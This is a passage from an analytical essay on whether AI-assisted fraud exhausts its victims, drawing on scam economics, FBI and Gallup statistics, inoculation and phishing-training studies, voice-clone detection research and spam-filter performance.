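A new release can raise O(t), but deleting a model from a website cannot lower it, because copies remain. Suppose a company finds in January that its closed model is dangerously good at something. It can restrict the model immediately, but if open models lag closed ones by four months, a downloadable model will be about as good by May. After that, the company's restrictions no longer keep the ability from people who can run the open model. The lag is therefore roughly how long a developer's restrictions give everyone else to prepare.

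The lag may be longer for some abilities than for others, and the result for cyber tasks rests on only two models. The largest open models also need expensive computers, which most people don't have at home, although criminals can rent them. The lag will hold only if developers keep publishing weights. If they stopped, O(t) would stay where it was, apart from whatever people could add by adapting the existing models. The ageing argument would be strongest in that case, because nothing newer would replace the files already in circulation.

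Even then, ageing would not reduce every harm equally. A hacking tool has to get past defences that improve each year, so an unchanged model should gradually become less dangerous, at least to people who install their updates. Fake nudes face no such defences, so if a model from 2022 could make an image that humiliated someone at her school, it can still do so in 2026.

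## Does AI-assisted fraud run out of victims?

Fraud strictly meets the first condition for burnout, a finite number of susceptible people. In practice, burnout depends on whether fraudsters use up potential victims faster than new ones appear, and on whether fraud becomes unprofitable once victims are scarce. AI affects both by making more people worth the effort to deceive.

### Why a scammer might want to sound implausible

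Many people know the email in which a stranger in Nigeria offers a share of a stolen fortune. *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012), by Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley, explains why the senders might name Nigeria even though they could easily claim to be from somewhere less notorious. Sending emails costs almost nothing, but somebody has to answer the replies. StatsChat's *Why Nigeria?* (2012) describes people who reply and later drop out as the scammer's false positives, because they take up time and pay nothing. A ridiculous story puts most of them off at the start, so the people who do reply are unusually gullible.

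Suppose a scammer writes to a million people and takes $2,000 from each victim. The numbers of replies and victims here are invented:

| | Plausible story | Far-fetched story |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Victims | 80 | 40 |
| Money taken | $160,000 | $80,000 |
| Profit if each reply costs $10 to pursue | −$40,000 | $70,000 |
| Profit if each reply costs $0.10 to pursue | $158,000 | $79,900 |

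The far-fetched story yields half as many victims as the plausible one, but when each reply costs $10 to handle, it is the only one that makes money. If a language model can handle each conversation for ten cents, the plausible story becomes twice as profitable as the far-fetched one. Fraud could therefore reach people who would have deleted the Nigerian email.

### The break-even rule

A target is worth pursuing if the scammer expects to take more than the attempt costs:

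p × G > C, or p > C/G

Here p is the chance of success, G is the gain from a success and C is the cost of pursuing one person. If G is $2,000 and C is $10, a fraudster breaks even at a success rate of 0.5%, or one in 200. If C falls to $0.10, the break-even rate is 0.005%, or one in 20,000.

How many more victims this produces depends on how susceptible people are. Take an imaginary town of 100,000 people:

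| Group | People | Chance of success | Worth $10? | Worth $0.10? | Expected victims if pursued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 1,000 | 2% | Yes | Yes | 20 |
| Ordinary | 30,000 | 0.1% | No | Yes | 30 |
| Wary | 69,000 | 0.001% | No | No | Fewer than 1 |

When the cost falls to ten cents, the number of worthwhile targets becomes 31 times larger, but the number of victims rises only from 20 to 50. The added targets are harder to fool, which is why fraudsters didn't pursue them before.

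The table assumes the scammer can tell these groups apart. A scammer who can't has only the town's average chance of success to go by, which is about 0.05%. At $10 per person, pursuing everyone loses money, so the scammer needs a way to screen people, but at ten cents per person, pursuing the whole town is profitable.

Herley's model matters for burnout because it contains something like a herd immunity threshold. As potential victims become rarer, the share of them that a scammer can profitably attack falls much faster than their number. In one of his examples, when victims become ten times rarer, the scammer finds a thousand times fewer of them. A scam could therefore become unprofitable while many gullible people remain, much as an epidemic with R0 = 2.5 ends with 11% of people still susceptible. But cheaper attacks lower this threshold. If the scammer in the example pursues everyone,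 cutting the cost of each attack from $10 to ten cents means victims can be 100 times rarer before the scam loses money.

Cheaper conversation does not lower costs that arise only after a victim has paid, such as laundering the money. These costs reduce the gain from each victim who pays. If they halved it, both break-even rates would double and the gap between them would remain. The saving may also be smaller where labour is already very cheap. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarises complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes cryptocurrency investment scams in which criminal organisations in Southeast Asia force trafficked people to do the work.

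Cheaper attacks also make smaller thefts worthwhile. A scammer trying to steal $100 needs a 10% success rate to break even if each attempt costs $10, but only 0.1% if it costs ten cents. People with little money therefore become worthwhile targets. About 31% of American adults could cover an unexpected expense of at most $500 from savings, according to Federal Reserve figures cited in Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026). One woman Gallup interviewed had lost $100 to a fake job offer and was relying on food pantries.

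### How the pool refills

If each campaign deceives 2% of the people in the trusting group who haven't yet been deceived, and nobody is deceived twice, half of the group will have been deceived after about 35 campaigns. With one campaign a week, that takes eight months. For the ordinary group, at 0.1% per campaign, it takes about 13 years. So fraudsters could run out of the most trusting people fairly quickly, but only if no new ones replaced them.

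Changing the pretext is the quickest way for fraudsters to replace lost victims, because someone who has learned to ignore one story may still believe another. In 2025 the FBI warned about criminals posing as health insurers, senior officials, law firms and the FBI's own complaint centre. After another of Gallup's interviewees posted online that her cats were missing, a caller claimed one was at an emergency vet and needed surgery costing more than $780. AARP (2026), an organisation for older Americans, finds that people are getting better at recognising common tactics, though many still take risks.

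New potential victims also appear as people open their first bank account or retire with savings. Age seems to affect how much people lose more than how often they are deceived. Gallup found that people in different age groups were victimised at similar rates, while the average loss in complaints to the FBI was $38,500 for people aged 60 or over, compared with $20,699 overall.

This turnover is slow. If adulthood lasts about 60 years, newcomers replace roughly 1.7% of adults each year. But 6% of American adults told Gallup they had lost money to a scam in 2025. If being scammed once made people permanently immune, there would not be enough newcomers to sustain that rate.

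Fraud can continue partly because some people are scammed more than once. Gallup found that 24% of adults had been scammed at some point and 10% more than once. Aspen Institute's *A Pervasive Threat* (2025) reports a similar share of repeat victims, 10.6%. If scams struck everyone at random with equal probability, and 24% had been scammed at least once, only about 3% would have been scammed more than once. Older people have had more years in which to be scammed, which explains some of the difference. Victims may also become more careful after a scam but have started out much more trusting than average. Still, one scam clearly doesn't give people the lasting immunity that the SIR model assumes.

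Some scams even make their victims more susceptible to further fraud. In two-thirds of the cases reported to Gallup, the victim recovered none of the money, and fraudsters exploit this by offering to get it back for a fee. The FBI received 10,516 complaints about these recovery scams in 2025, with losses of $1.4 billion. That sum may include what the victims lost in the original scam, so the fake recovery services probably took less. In the SIR model, by contrast, nobody becomes easier to infect after recovering.

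### Too many fraudsters chasing the same money

*A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) argues that phishing, which means tricking people into handing over passwords or other personal information, usually by email, does deplete its supply of victims. The paper compares phishing to fishing in waters open to anyone, where each new boat leaves fewer fish for the others.

In their model, the pool of money that phishers could steal, X, changes as follows:

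dX/dt = f(X) − mH

Here f(X) is the rate at which the pool grows without phishing, and H is the amount phishers steal per unit of time. The factor m is at least 1, because a victim who loses one dollar may guard the rest more carefully. The pool is stable when H = f(X)/m. The amount phishers can sustainably steal is zero if nobody phishes, and also zero if they trick everyone every day, because nothing is left to steal. It therefore rises with total effort, reaches a peak and then falls.

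One gang that controlled all phishing would never go past the peak, since it would be working harder to steal less. Independent phishers keep arriving for as long as the average phisher earns more than they could elsewhere. They stop when

H(E)/E = a

where E is total effort and a is the cost of a unit of effort, including the wages that a phisher gives up. To see what this implies, assume for illustration that the annual haul in millions of dollars is H = 0.04 × E × (100 − E):

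| Cost per unit of effort | Effort when newcomers stop arriving | Total stolen |
|---|---|---|
| $3.2 million | 20 | $64 million |
| $2 million | 50 | $100 million |
| $0.8 million | 80 | $64 million |
| $0.04 million | 99 | $4 million |

As phishing gets cheaper, the total stolen rises at first and then falls. Herley and Florêncio thought phishing was already past the peak, partly because a survey firm estimated that two-thirds of the population had received phishing emails. If they were right, automation would reduce the total stolen. Herley told Dark Reading, in *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job*, that when a job becomes automated, it pays like low-skilled work.

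Herley and Florêncio estimated that phishing cost Americans about $61 million a year. This assumes that 0.37% of 165 million internet users typed a password into a phishing site each year, that half of those people had their accounts compromised, and that each lost $200. They warn that the result could easily be off by a factor of two or more. Even so, it was about one-fiftieth of a leading survey estimate. It comes to $540 each if shared equally among the 113,000 participants other researchers had counted in one underground market.

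The conclusion depends on the fraud being past the peak. Herley and Florêncio allow two exceptions, where something keeps newcomers out or where costs exceed even the largest haul. The first row of the table illustrates the second exception, and a fraud that requires weeks of conversation with each victim could easily be another example. If so, AI would increase the total stolen by moving that fraud towards the peak, even while making mass phishing less rewarding.

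The FBI's figures are consistent with this split. Phishing and spoofing accounted for 19% of complaints in 2025 but only 1% of losses. Investment fraud, which often involves long conversations, accounted for 7% of complaints and 41% of losses. Phishing may do more damage than the 1% figure indicates, because a stolen password can be the first step in a fraud that the FBI counts in another category.

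Herley and Florêncio also take the size of the pool as given, and they exclude the money of people too savvy to fall for phishing. If AI produces messages that fool some of those people, it adds their money to the pool, and the whole curve shifts upward.

Scammers are not close to running out of money to steal. Gallup estimates from victims' reports that scams cost American adults $68 billion in 2025. That is less than 0.05% of the wealth of American households, which own well over $150 trillion after debts, though much of it is in homes and pensions that are hard to steal by telephone. The largest frauds are more likely to exhaust their individual victims, because a person may save $500 again within months but probably won't rebuild a lost pension.

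People's attention may be scarcer. In June 2026, AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* found that 92% of American adults encounter scam attempts at least once a month. Gallup, which asked about them differently, put the daily figure at 41% for 2025. People who get this many suspicious messages may stop answering strangers altogether, so each scammer's messages reduce the response to everyone else's. They may also miss genuine messages from their bank. Herley and Florêncio considered this loss of trust a bigger problem than the stolen money.

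Even if they are right about depletion, phishing becomes endemic in their model, at a level where the average phisher earns no more than in another job. It could persist even if every phisher gave up after a few disappointing months, since stories of easy money would keep attracting new ones. Depletion would make premise 3 partly wrong, because fraud would be using up what it depends on, but the harm would continue.

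### What depletion would look like in the data

Scam attempts can rise whether or not victims are running out. Profitable fraud attracts more fraudsters, but fraudsters who are earning less may also send more messages to make up for it. Depletion would show up as a falling return per attempt. If the pool of victims were badly overexploited, the total stolen would fall while attempts continued to rise.

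The most direct test would compare people who have received the same pretext many times with similar people who have never seen it. If the first group responded less often, that would be evidence that the pretext was losing its effect. If a new pretext restored the response rate, the depletion would be temporary. Fraudsters have some of this information about their own campaigns, but public statistics mostly record successful scams that victims chose to report.

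The FBI's data provide a weak substitute, the average loss per complaint. If fraudsters had already taken the easiest large sums, we might expect this average to fall. For complainants aged 60 or over, dividing losses by complaints gives:

| Type of fraud | Complaints, 2023 | Complaints, 2025 | Average loss, 2023 | Average loss, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 6,443 | 16,926 | $193,000 | $208,000 |
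| Confidence and romance | 6,740 | 10,188 | $53,000 | $57,000 |
| Technical support | 17,696 | 21,334 | $33,000 | $49,000 |
| Government impersonation | 3,517 | 8,628 | $51,000 | $48,000 |

Inflation could account for much of the increase in the first two rows. But complaints about investment fraud more than doubled and the average loss did not fall, which would be surprising if few potential victims were left.

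Across all ages, complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud rose by 48% in 2025 while losses rose by 25%, so the average loss per complaint fell by about 16%. This could be an early sign of depletion, or it could mean that fraudsters are now pursuing people with less money, as the break-even rule predicts when attacks get cheaper. Complaint figures can't distinguish between these explanations, and they also depend on how willing people are to report. Victims reported only 13% of the scams in Gallup's survey to the Federal Trade Commission or federal law enforcement.

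### How much of the fraud involves AI

The FBI first published figures for AI-related complaints in its report for 2025. It counted 22,364 such complaints (2.2% of all complaints), with losses of about $893 million (4.3% of all losses). The FBI classes a complaint as AI-related if it mentions AI, so the figures include cases in which the victim only suspected AI and omit those in which the victim never noticed it.

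The average AI-related loss was almost $40,000, about twice the average for all complaints. Most of this difference seems to come from investment fraud, which causes large losses with or without AI and accounted for about 71% of the AI-related losses. Within investment fraud, the average loss was about $145,000 when the complaint referred to AI and $118,500 overall. This smaller gap could mean that AI makes fraud more effective, or that better-organised fraudsters adopted it first.

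The FBI notes that AI-related investment losses of $632 million are small next to total investment losses of more than $8 billion, and infers that many victims don't realise AI was involved. This is plausible, but the gap could also exist because most investment fraudsters weren't using AI.

Gallup asked about AI directly in a survey of 5,173 adults that it ran with the Stop Scams Alliance in early 2026. Of the 472 respondents who said that they or someone in their household had lost money to a scam in 2025, 12% said the scam included AI or a deepfake, with a margin of error of up to 5.2 percentage points. This is several times the FBI's share of complaints. Both figures depend on what victims noticed, but they measure different things. The scams in Gallup's survey were mostly small, with a median loss of $500, and few reached federal agencies.

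Some larger estimates add little new evidence. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America, a campaign group, puts losses to AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. The group's estimates for AI-enabled fraud and for all online crime are both about seven times the FBI's, so its AI estimate appears to be the FBI's figure with a general adjustment for unreported crime.

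Surveys that don't start from complaints can also be unreliable, because a few large losses can dominate the average. Gallup's $68 billion estimate has a 95% confidence interval of $33 billion to $114 billion. Herley and Florêncio describe a government survey of identity theft in which a single doubtful answer would have raised the national estimate from $15.6 billion to $27.9 billion.

Fraud was growing quickly before modern chatbots were available. Losses reported to the FBI rose about 145% in two years, from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT was not released until the end of November 2022. Losses then roughly doubled over the next three years, to $20.9 billion. AI may have contributed to this later growth, which might otherwise have slowed further, but growth did not obviously accelerate when chatbots arrived.

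Complaints to the FBI rose by 17% in 2025, from 859,532 to 1,008,597 (HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*), and losses rose by about $4.3 billion. Even if all $893 million in AI-related losses were new that year and would not have happened without AI, they would explain only about a fifth of the increase in losses. AI's true contribution could be larger if many victims did not notice that AI was used, or much smaller if the fraudsters would have succeeded without it.

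Experiments can measure AI's contribution more directly, because researchers can give some people the AI version and others an alternative. In 2024, Fred Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 participants. Generic emails got 12% of recipients to click on a link, while emails that human experts had tailored to each person got 54%. Fully automated AI emails, which were also tailored, got 54% too. In terms of the break-even rule, AI achieved the same chance of success as the experts with much less human work.

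AI may also make scams that involve longer conversations more likely to succeed. In 2025, Gilad Gressel and colleagues compared a language model with human operators over a week of text messages, in a small experiment modelled on romance scams. They found that 46% of participants complied with requests from the model, compared with 18% for the human operators.

These success rates would be far above break-even if they applied to stealing money, but clicking on a link or agreeing to a harmless request is a much smaller step than sending $2,000. The experiments also measured only the response to a first campaign. Testing for depletion would mean targeting the same people repeatedly for months, with both old and new pretexts, to see whether the response fell and how much it recovered.

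## How long learned skepticism lasts

Someone who has seen through one scam may be harder to fool the next time. If that wariness lasted for years, it could protect people from fraud roughly as recovering from measles protects them from catching it again, and premise 4, that society cannot supply lasting immunity, would be doubtful. Experience alone seems unlikely to give that protection, since many victims fall for a second scam. Deliberate training might work better, and psychologists have tried to model it on vaccines.

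### From tooth-brushing to online games

In 1961, the psychologist William McGuire proposed psychological inoculation, which means exposing people to a weakened form of an argument or manipulation technique, with an explanation, so that they resist it later. He proposed it as a way to strengthen "cultural truisms", beliefs so widely shared that the students he tested had never needed to defend them, such as that people should brush their teeth after meals. McGuire expected these beliefs to give way easily under attack, much as a person who grew up without germs would have little resistance to them.

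An inoculation starts with a warning that someone may try to mislead people. In theory, this makes them feel threatened, which motivates them to defend themselves. They then see a weak or obviously flawed example of the manipulation. They either read what is wrong with it or work that out themselves, so they have an answer ready when someone tries to manipulate them.

Many current versions teach people to recognise techniques instead of defending one particular belief. In the online game *Bad News*, players spread made-up stories on a simulated social network, using six common tricks such as polarisation and conspiracy theories. Short videos each teach one trick, and researchers have shown them as advertisements to more than 5 million American YouTube users. Learning to recognise techniques could matter a lot for fraud, because fraudsters change their pretexts faster than anyone can warn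 about each one.

### What fades and what brings it back

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 participants on how quickly the protection fades. The experiments tested a written message, the *Bad News* game and a video about manipulative emotional language. Participants took a test on the same day, eight or nine days later, or 29 days later, and some had a booster in between.

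In the test of the written message, people saw a petition falsely suggesting that scientists disagree about whether humans cause global warming. Among people without the inoculation, the average estimate of scientific agreement fell from 84% to 80%. Among people who had read the message first, it rose from 85% to 92%, so they seem to have learned from the message as well as being protected by it. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, compared with people who had no inoculation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

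| Format | Same day | 8–9 days | 29 days | 29 days, with booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written message | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| *Bad News* game | 0.78 | 0.24 (may be chance) | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Video | 0.30 | — | 0.23 | 0.25–0.44 |

The evidence on how long the effect of video lasts is inconsistent. Maertens and colleagues write in their abstract that video can stay effective for a month, but in their discussion that its effect lost significance within two weeks.

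The written message lost about half its effect in eight days. If it had kept halving at that pace, only 0.07 would have been left after 29 days, but the measured effect was 0.28. Memory tends to fade in the same way, with most of the forgetting soon after the lesson. How much people remembered of the inoculation also predicted their resistance better than how motivated they felt. A booster video that repeated how to spot manipulative language raised the effect to 0.44. One that only repeated how dangerous misinformation is left it at 0.26, hardly better than no booster. A bank that wants careful customers should probably send reminders that explain how the trick works rather than ones meant to frighten them.

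Other estimates of how long the effect lasts vary widely. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* describes a 2021 study led by Maertens, in which the benefit of playing a misinformation game for 15 minutes wore off after two months, or three months among people who took repeated tests. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement by the American Psychological Association, says the effect lasts at least one week, and three months or more with brief reminders. But *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family* cites a case in which the effect dropped from 0.95 to 0.28 within a week.

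Suppose the protection halves every month, which is a generous reading of these results. With one lesson a year, people would average only about 12% of their first-day protection. A lesson every three months would raise this to 42%, and a monthly one to 72%. Frequent lessons could help a good deal, but only if someone keeps funding them and people stay attentive.

### Phishing training at a hospital system

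Attention was the difficulty at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system in California. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed how 19,789 of its employees responded to simulated phishing emails, sent by the hospital about once a month for eight months in 2023. This is close to the experiment that would show whether people stop falling for fraud after repeated attempts, since the same employees kept receiving fakes with different pretexts.

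All employees also had to take an online security course every year. Because they had started their jobs at different times, some had finished the course days before a fake email arrived and others many months before. If the course worked and then wore off, people who had just taken it should have clicked less. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between time since the course and the chance of clicking, and the slight trend ran the other way. Even people in their first month after the course did no better than those who had last taken it more than a year earlier. So the course probably gave little protection to begin with, unless it wore off within days. Course dates were not assigned at random, so this evidence is weaker than an experiment would provide.

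The hospital did use random assignment for its other kind of training. In four of five equal groups, employees who clicked on a fake email landed on a page of advice, while those in the fifth group saw an error message. On average, the trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower. The choice of email mattered far more. A message about an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, while one about the vacation policy fooled 30.8%. A fraudster who uses AI to write a more tempting email could easily raise the click rate by more than this training lowers it.

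The share of employees who had clicked at least once rose from about 10% in the first month to 56% by the eighth. It would have reached about 65% if everyone had been equally likely to click on any given email. The actual figure isn't much lower, so the clicks came from a large part of the workforce, not just a small gullible group.

Few people absorbed the training. More than half of all visits to the advice pages ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of the lessons. Those who had completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later, but they may already have been more careful. Among employees who got a plain page of text, each additional lesson completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking. Only people who keep clicking can complete several lessons, so this doesn't prove that the lessons made people more likely to click.

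Training employees to spot phishing may not make them less likely to fall for it. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a 15-month study of about 14,000 employees, half of the participants saw a training page if they clicked on a fake phishing email. In that half, 801 people clicked on two or more fake emails, compared with 647 in the other half. A smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found a small benefit from training. But according to Ho and colleagues, emails that only warned of consequences for failing the next test worked just as well, so employees may mainly have needed a reminder that phishing exists. The follow-up also points to overconfidence as a possible side effect.

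Training appears more effective in the laboratory, where volunteers may spend 15 minutes on a lesson that an employee would close at once. Even in the laboratory, the benefit fades. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which people scored no better on security quizzes four or five months after training than they had before it. In one case, the improvement was gone after a month.

### Telling fakes apart or distrusting everything

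A person can reject more fakes without getting any better at recognising them. For example, someone who receives 50 fake and 50 genuine messages might reject 30 of the fakes and 10 of the genuine ones. If a training course then makes them more suspicious of every message, they might reject 40 of the fakes but also 20 of the genuine ones.

Psychologists separate the two effects with signal detection theory. It assumes that every message gives an impression of being more or less suspicious, and that a person rejects whatever exceeds some threshold. Distrust lowers the threshold. Discernment is the distance between the typical fake and the typical genuine message, and the usual measure of it is

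d′ = z(F) − z(G)

F is the share of fakes a person rejects, G is the share of genuine messages they reject, and z converts each share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve.

| | Fakes rejected | Genuine messages rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 20% | 1.1 |
| More distrust | 80% | 40% | 1.1 |
| More discernment | 80% | 20% | 1.7 |

A test that contains only fakes would give the last two rows the same score. The difference between them gets larger when most messages are genuine. If only ten messages in a thousand are fake, the distrustful person catches two more fakes than before and turns away another 198 genuine messages. The extra distrust might still be worthwhile for calls from unknown numbers, if many of them are scams and missing a real one does little harm.

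*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five studies of inoculation games and concluded that the games made players more distrustful of news without making them better at telling true from false. Other researchers got similar results with new data. Four teams repeated an early *Bad News* experiment with more true posts and found that the game reduced belief in true posts as much, or nearly as much, as in false ones. An Indian study had found that players became better at telling true from false, but all its participants judged the same set of headlines before the game and the same different set afterwards. When researchers repeated the study and switched the two sets for some participants, they found no significant improvement overall, so the original result may have appeared only because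 the second set was easier.

Inoculation researchers have replied by changing the games and by analysing more data. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, found that adding exercises with feedback to the games improved discernment. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, applied the same kind of analysis to 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos consistently improved discernment. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, points out that the 33 experiments were the inoculation researchers' own.

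The larger analysis deserves more weight than five studies, but the replications cast doubt on whether every inoculation game teaches discernment. The difference between discernment and general distrust also affects the evidence on durability. The *Bad News* experiment by Maertens and colleagues mainly tested how reliable people thought misleading posts were, so the effect that faded may have been partly general distrust. The phishing experiment in San Diego has the same weakness, because it didn't measure how many genuine emails the employees ignored.

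### Cues that go out of date

A lesson can stop working even if it is remembered. People have long heard that bad spelling gives away a fraudulent email, but language models can write these emails without spelling mistakes. Someone who relies on the old rule might trust a well-written fake more than someone who never learned the rule would.

Boosters don't solve this problem. If a cue loses half its value every year because the fakes improve, it has a quarter of its value left after two years, however well people remember it. Someone then has to find a cue that still works and teach it to people.

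*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) describes an experiment with clones of 220 people's voices. Each clone was made from two recordings, using a commercial service that costs as little as $5 a month. The study's 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the typical listener judged the speakers to be the same person 83% of the time. When the clips were of two different people with similar voices, the figure was 11%.

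Another 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each voice was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices (a d′ of roughly 0.7), compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

A real call differs from this test in ways that could make a fake voice easier or harder to detect. The clips averaged only about five seconds, and people did better with longer ones. The listeners had also never met the speakers, while a grandmother knows her grandson's voice. But the listeners knew that some of the voices were fake, and a grandmother who thinks her grandson is in jail probably isn't listening for signs of a fake.

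Earlier studies with less advanced voice software found accuracies of 70–80%. The lower figures here are consistent with the old cues disappearing, though the studies differed in too many ways to prove it. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, also from 2025, found that under certain conditions listeners could not tell AI-generated voices from real ones and tended to call clones human.

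Training people to recognise AI-generated voices has not helped much so far. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026) found that a short training session changed how listeners' brains responded to these voices but did not make them better at identifying the voices. The researchers hope that specialised training could teach people to use the differences their brains pick up. That might work if voices made by the next generation of software still have those differences.

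People may be influenced by a video even when they recognise it as fake. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026) found that deepfake videos still influenced people who had read a warning that the video was fake and said they believed the warning.

### When genuine evidence looks fake

If people know that anything could be fake, a guilty person can dismiss real evidence as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this advantage the liar's dividend. They argue that teaching the public about deepfakes makes such lies more believable, according to a summary by the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute.

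In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether politicians benefit from lying about real scandals. They ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults between 2021 and 2022. Participants read about or watched a real incident in which one of four politicians had said something embarrassing. They then saw a response that the researchers had written and attributed to the politician. In some versions, the politician said that nobody can know what is true any more. In others, the politician blamed the story on political opponents.

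Among people who had only read about the incident, both claims raised support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with saying nothing. In the first experiment, the share who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Among people who had seen the video, three of four comparisons showed no clear effect. In the fourth, from November 2022, blaming opponents raised support. By then, 92% of participants had heard of deepfakes, up from 78% in early 2021, but the survey also took place just after an election, so party loyalty may explain the difference.

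It is unclear how much of this dividend depends on fakes. Claiming misinformation worked better than apologising, but not significantly better than a plain denial, which politicians have always been able to make. The claims also did not reduce trust in the media compared with silence. In another experiment by the same researchers, a fact-check could eliminate the gain.

Video may be losing some of its protection against false claims that it is fake. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine video of an American politician slurring words during a speech. Participants who read a false claim that the video was a deepfake rated the politician's leadership about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who read an apology, and were more inclined to think that someone had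 manipulated the video.

This comparison probably exaggerates the liar's dividend, because an apology confirms that the video is real. Without a group that saw no response to the video, we can't tell how much the lie helped and how much the apology hurt. Grohmann and colleagues estimate that only about a sixth of the difference came from people doubting the video.

Participants in both sets of experiments received no training first, so the results don't show whether education makes the liar's dividend larger. Blanket distrust probably would, because the distrustful person in the table rejects twice as many genuine messages as before, and some of those might be evidence against a politician or a warning from a bank. A scammer can also exploit this distrust by telling the victim that the bank's warning is the real scam.

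### Habits that do not depend on spotting the fake

Someone who gets a call that sounds like a relative asking for money can hang up and call that relative back on a number they already have. This works even if the voice is a perfect imitation, because it tests whether the caller can be reached on the relative's phone. A real relative answers and explains again, so the habit catches impostors without turning away relatives in real emergencies.

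What prompts the call back makes a big difference. If people call back only when a voice sounds odd, they still depend on their ears. Suppose a person notices 61% of clones, as in Barrington and colleagues' test, and that better software later reduces this to 30%. The last row assumes that the person calls back after 80% of all requests for money, whatever the voice sounds like, and relies on listening for the rest:

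| Habit | Clones caught now | Clones caught later |
|---|---|---|
| Listen for signs of a fake | 61% | 30% |
| Call back if the voice sounds odd | 61% at most | 30% at most |
| Call back after 80% of requests for money | 92% | 86% |

The 80% is a guess, and frightened people may do much worse. Scammers often insist there is no time to call anyone, or give out a number of their own. A criminal who has taken over the relative's phone number could also pass the test.

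Calling back does little against frauds in which the victim trusts a stranger from the start. If someone who has spent two months messaging a supposed investment adviser calls the adviser's usual number, the fraudster will answer. Investment fraud causes the largest losses reported to the FBI, so calling back would fail to prevent much of the damage. A different rule, such as asking someone outside the conversation before sending a large sum, might help, but it is harder to follow for people who may be embarrassed or sworn to secrecy.

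People also have to learn and remember these habits, and most of the hospital employees didn't stay on the training page long enough to learn much. Still, "call back on a number you already have" is short, and next year's reminder can repeat it word for word. An employer can also require the accounts department to call the supplier on a number already in the company's files before sending money to a new bank account.

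## Filters and barriers as a substitute for immunity

A spam filter protects even people who have learned nothing about fraud, because it blocks most of the messages that might deceive them. In the epidemic formula R = R0 × s × c, the filter lowers transmission (c), as isolating patients does, but leaves the susceptible share (s) unchanged. The protection therefore lasts only as long as the filter works.

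### Email spam

Email is the strongest case for this kind of protection. The receiving server's filter first checks the sender's address against records of who has sent spam before. Spammers could get around this by forging a reputable sender's address, so email providers added authentication. The owner of a domain lists the servers that may send its mail and adds a cryptographic signature to each message, which makes the domain much harder to impersonate. Classifiers trained on earlier messages then score the text, links and attachments.

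Spam is still very common. Kaspersky (2026), a security company, classed 44.99% of the email traffic it monitored in 2025 as spam. Bisson (2018) reports that Kaspersky's figure for 2017 was about 56%, down 1.68 points from 2016. These are the company's own figures, and the share could have fallen partly because people send more genuine email.

Good filters stop nearly all spam. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) describes an independent test in which Virus Bulletin sent 97,781 spam emails and 1,177 legitimate ones to 11 products in May 2026. Eight of the products caught between 99.90% and 99.99% of the spam and blocked no legitimate messages. If 45% of email is spam, someone who gets 20 genuine emails a day is also sent about 16 spam emails. A filter that catches 99.9% of them lets one through roughly every two months.

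These results probably overstate how well filters work in general. Half of the companies in the test kept their results private, and much of the spam came from decoy addresses, which don't receive emails tailored to a real person. But the best filters have performed at this level for a long time. Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam comparative review March 2016* (2016) reports that one product caught 99.95% of spam. Since then, language models have come to write about half of spam, according to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025). Barracuda sells email filters, and its data cover only messages it detected. Still, AI-written spam hasn't overwhelmed the best filters.

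The hardest messages to catch are sent through trusted services or accounts, because authentication can establish which system sent a message but not whether the person using that system is honest. In one example that Răileanu and Luca describe, an attacker sent a fake warning about a suspended web domain through Jira, a service that companies use to handle support requests. The email carried a valid signature from Jira's owner because Jira had sent it. Another message came from a Microsoft 365 account that had probably been hijacked. It passed every authentication check, and the dangerous link was inside an attached document.

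A filter's protection can also lapse. Coro, one of the eight successful products, caught 99.76% of spam in Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2025) for December, but only 92.76% in the March 2026 review, before recovering to 99.93% in May. It let through about 100 times as much spam in March as in May. The open-source filter Rspamd fell from 91.0% in the June 2025 review to 68.0% a year later. At 68%, the person with 20 genuine emails a day would also see about five spam emails.

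### The break-even blocking rate

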